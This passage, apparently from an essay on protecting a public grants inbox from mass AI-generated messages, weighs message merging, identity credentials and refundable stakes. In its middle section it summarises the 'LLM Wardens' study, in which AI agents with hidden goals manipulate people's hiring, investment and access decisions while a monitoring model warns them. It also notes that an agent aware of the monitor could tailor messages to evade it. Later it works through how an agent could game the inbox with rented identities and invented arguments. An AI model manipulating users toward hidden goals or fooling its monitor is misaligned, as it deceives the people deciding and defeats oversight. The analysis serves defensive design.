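Merging messages removes the false impression that thousands of people agree, but it can also hide real agreement among thousands of people. The US Environmental Protection Agency often publishes one representative letter for a campaign of identical ones. It received 121,798 comments on a recent water rule and published 2,095 of them, including 47 such letters, according to Marcum and Haddad. An elected board might reasonably want to know how many residents support each argument, and Marcum and Paine accept that totals can be a rough guide to public support.

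A system could show the number of senders beside each entry, but that number would mean little unless the senders were real, distinct people. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several US communities receiving floods of apparently fake comments against renewable energy. Merging the comments would have given the officials less to read, but they would still have needed to verify the senders before counting them.

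### Checking and third-party advice

Merging 1,000 messages that repeat the same lie leaves one entry that is still false. A single well-written but misleading message gets past a filter because it looks like a good message, and its sender pays the fee only once. The officer needs some way to check the claim, such as phoning the clinic or asking a third party for advice.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested an AI adviser, called a warden, in *LLM Wardens*. The warden watches a conversation between a person and an AI agent and can privately warn the person. It cannot block anything, and the person makes the decision.

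Each of the 120 participants had four conversations, in which they chose a job candidate, an investment and a business plan, and decided which files a coding agent could access. In two of the four, the agent had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Participants had a warden, a weaker model than the manipulative agent, in half of the conditions.

| | Without a warden | With a warden |
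|---|---|---|
| Manipulative agent got its way, with people | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Manipulative agent got its way, in simulations | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Change in honest agents' success, with people | – | −8.6 points |
| Change in honest agents' success, in simulations | – | −14.8 points |

The simulations replaced the participants with AI models and covered 14 kinds of decision. Even a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting cut the manipulative agent's success rate to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. The content of the warnings seemed to matter, since manipulation succeeded 23 percentage points more often when the warden could only announce a risk than when it could explain the risk fully.

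The hiring result is the most relevant to a grants officer because hiring also involves comparing applicants. The warden reduced manipulation by only 19 points in hiring, compared with 38 to 45 in the other three decisions, but the difference could have been chance because the study had only about 30 conversations for each decision in each condition. The warden also tended to mistake honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation.

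Wachowiak and colleagues' manipulative agents were trying to persuade the person, and their instructions did not mention the warden. An agent that knew about the warden could tailor its messages to both the person and the warden. The warden also doesn't save the officer time, and if it commented on all 60 messages a day, its comments might soon be as easy to ignore as the reminders in medical software.

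### One way to combine them

A public inbox could use merging to deal with repetition and keep charges for senders who want extra attention. Nobody seems to have tested this exact combination, but the foundation might run it like this:

1. Each operator, verified by a personhood credential, gets three free first-contact messages a month, which all of its agents share.
2. An AI system reads every message, splits it into separate points and merges the points that repeat each other. The officer sees one entry for each point.
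3. A sender who wants to send a fourth message, or wants a person to look at something the software hid or merged, puts down $10.
4. A member of staff who has no say in the grant reads the staked message. The sender gets the money back if it raises a new and relevant point, and otherwise the $10 goes to charity.

The student asks whether part-time students can apply. The software groups her message with four general questions about eligibility, and the officer's answer to the group does not mention part-time study. She writes again, which is still free, and this time her question gets its own entry. If the software merged it again, she could stake $10 to have a staff member read it, and she would get the money back unless that person made a mistake. The nurse's warning is also free and gets its own entry.

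The agent seeking the $100,000 grant would have sent about 990 free messages for a nearly 20% chance of success. Under this arrangement, sending that many takes 330 identities. If people rent theirs out for $5 a month, the operator pays $1,645 for the 329 it lacks. The software merges the messages into eight arguments. If the officer's decision depends on the number of different arguments rather than the number of messages, the agent's chance falls to about 1.5%, which is worth roughly $1,540, less than the identities cost.

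The agent would do better to send only eight messages, three free and five with stakes it expects to get back. If it could invent 30 arguments that passed as new and relevant, its chance would rise to about 5%. The foundation could keep the chance below 2% by showing the officer no more than ten entries about any one application. The applicant should choose the ten, because a rival could otherwise fill the list with weak arguments.

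The agent can still put a convincing lie in its first free message. Merging and stakes do not affect that message, so the foundation has to check the claim before it awards the grant.
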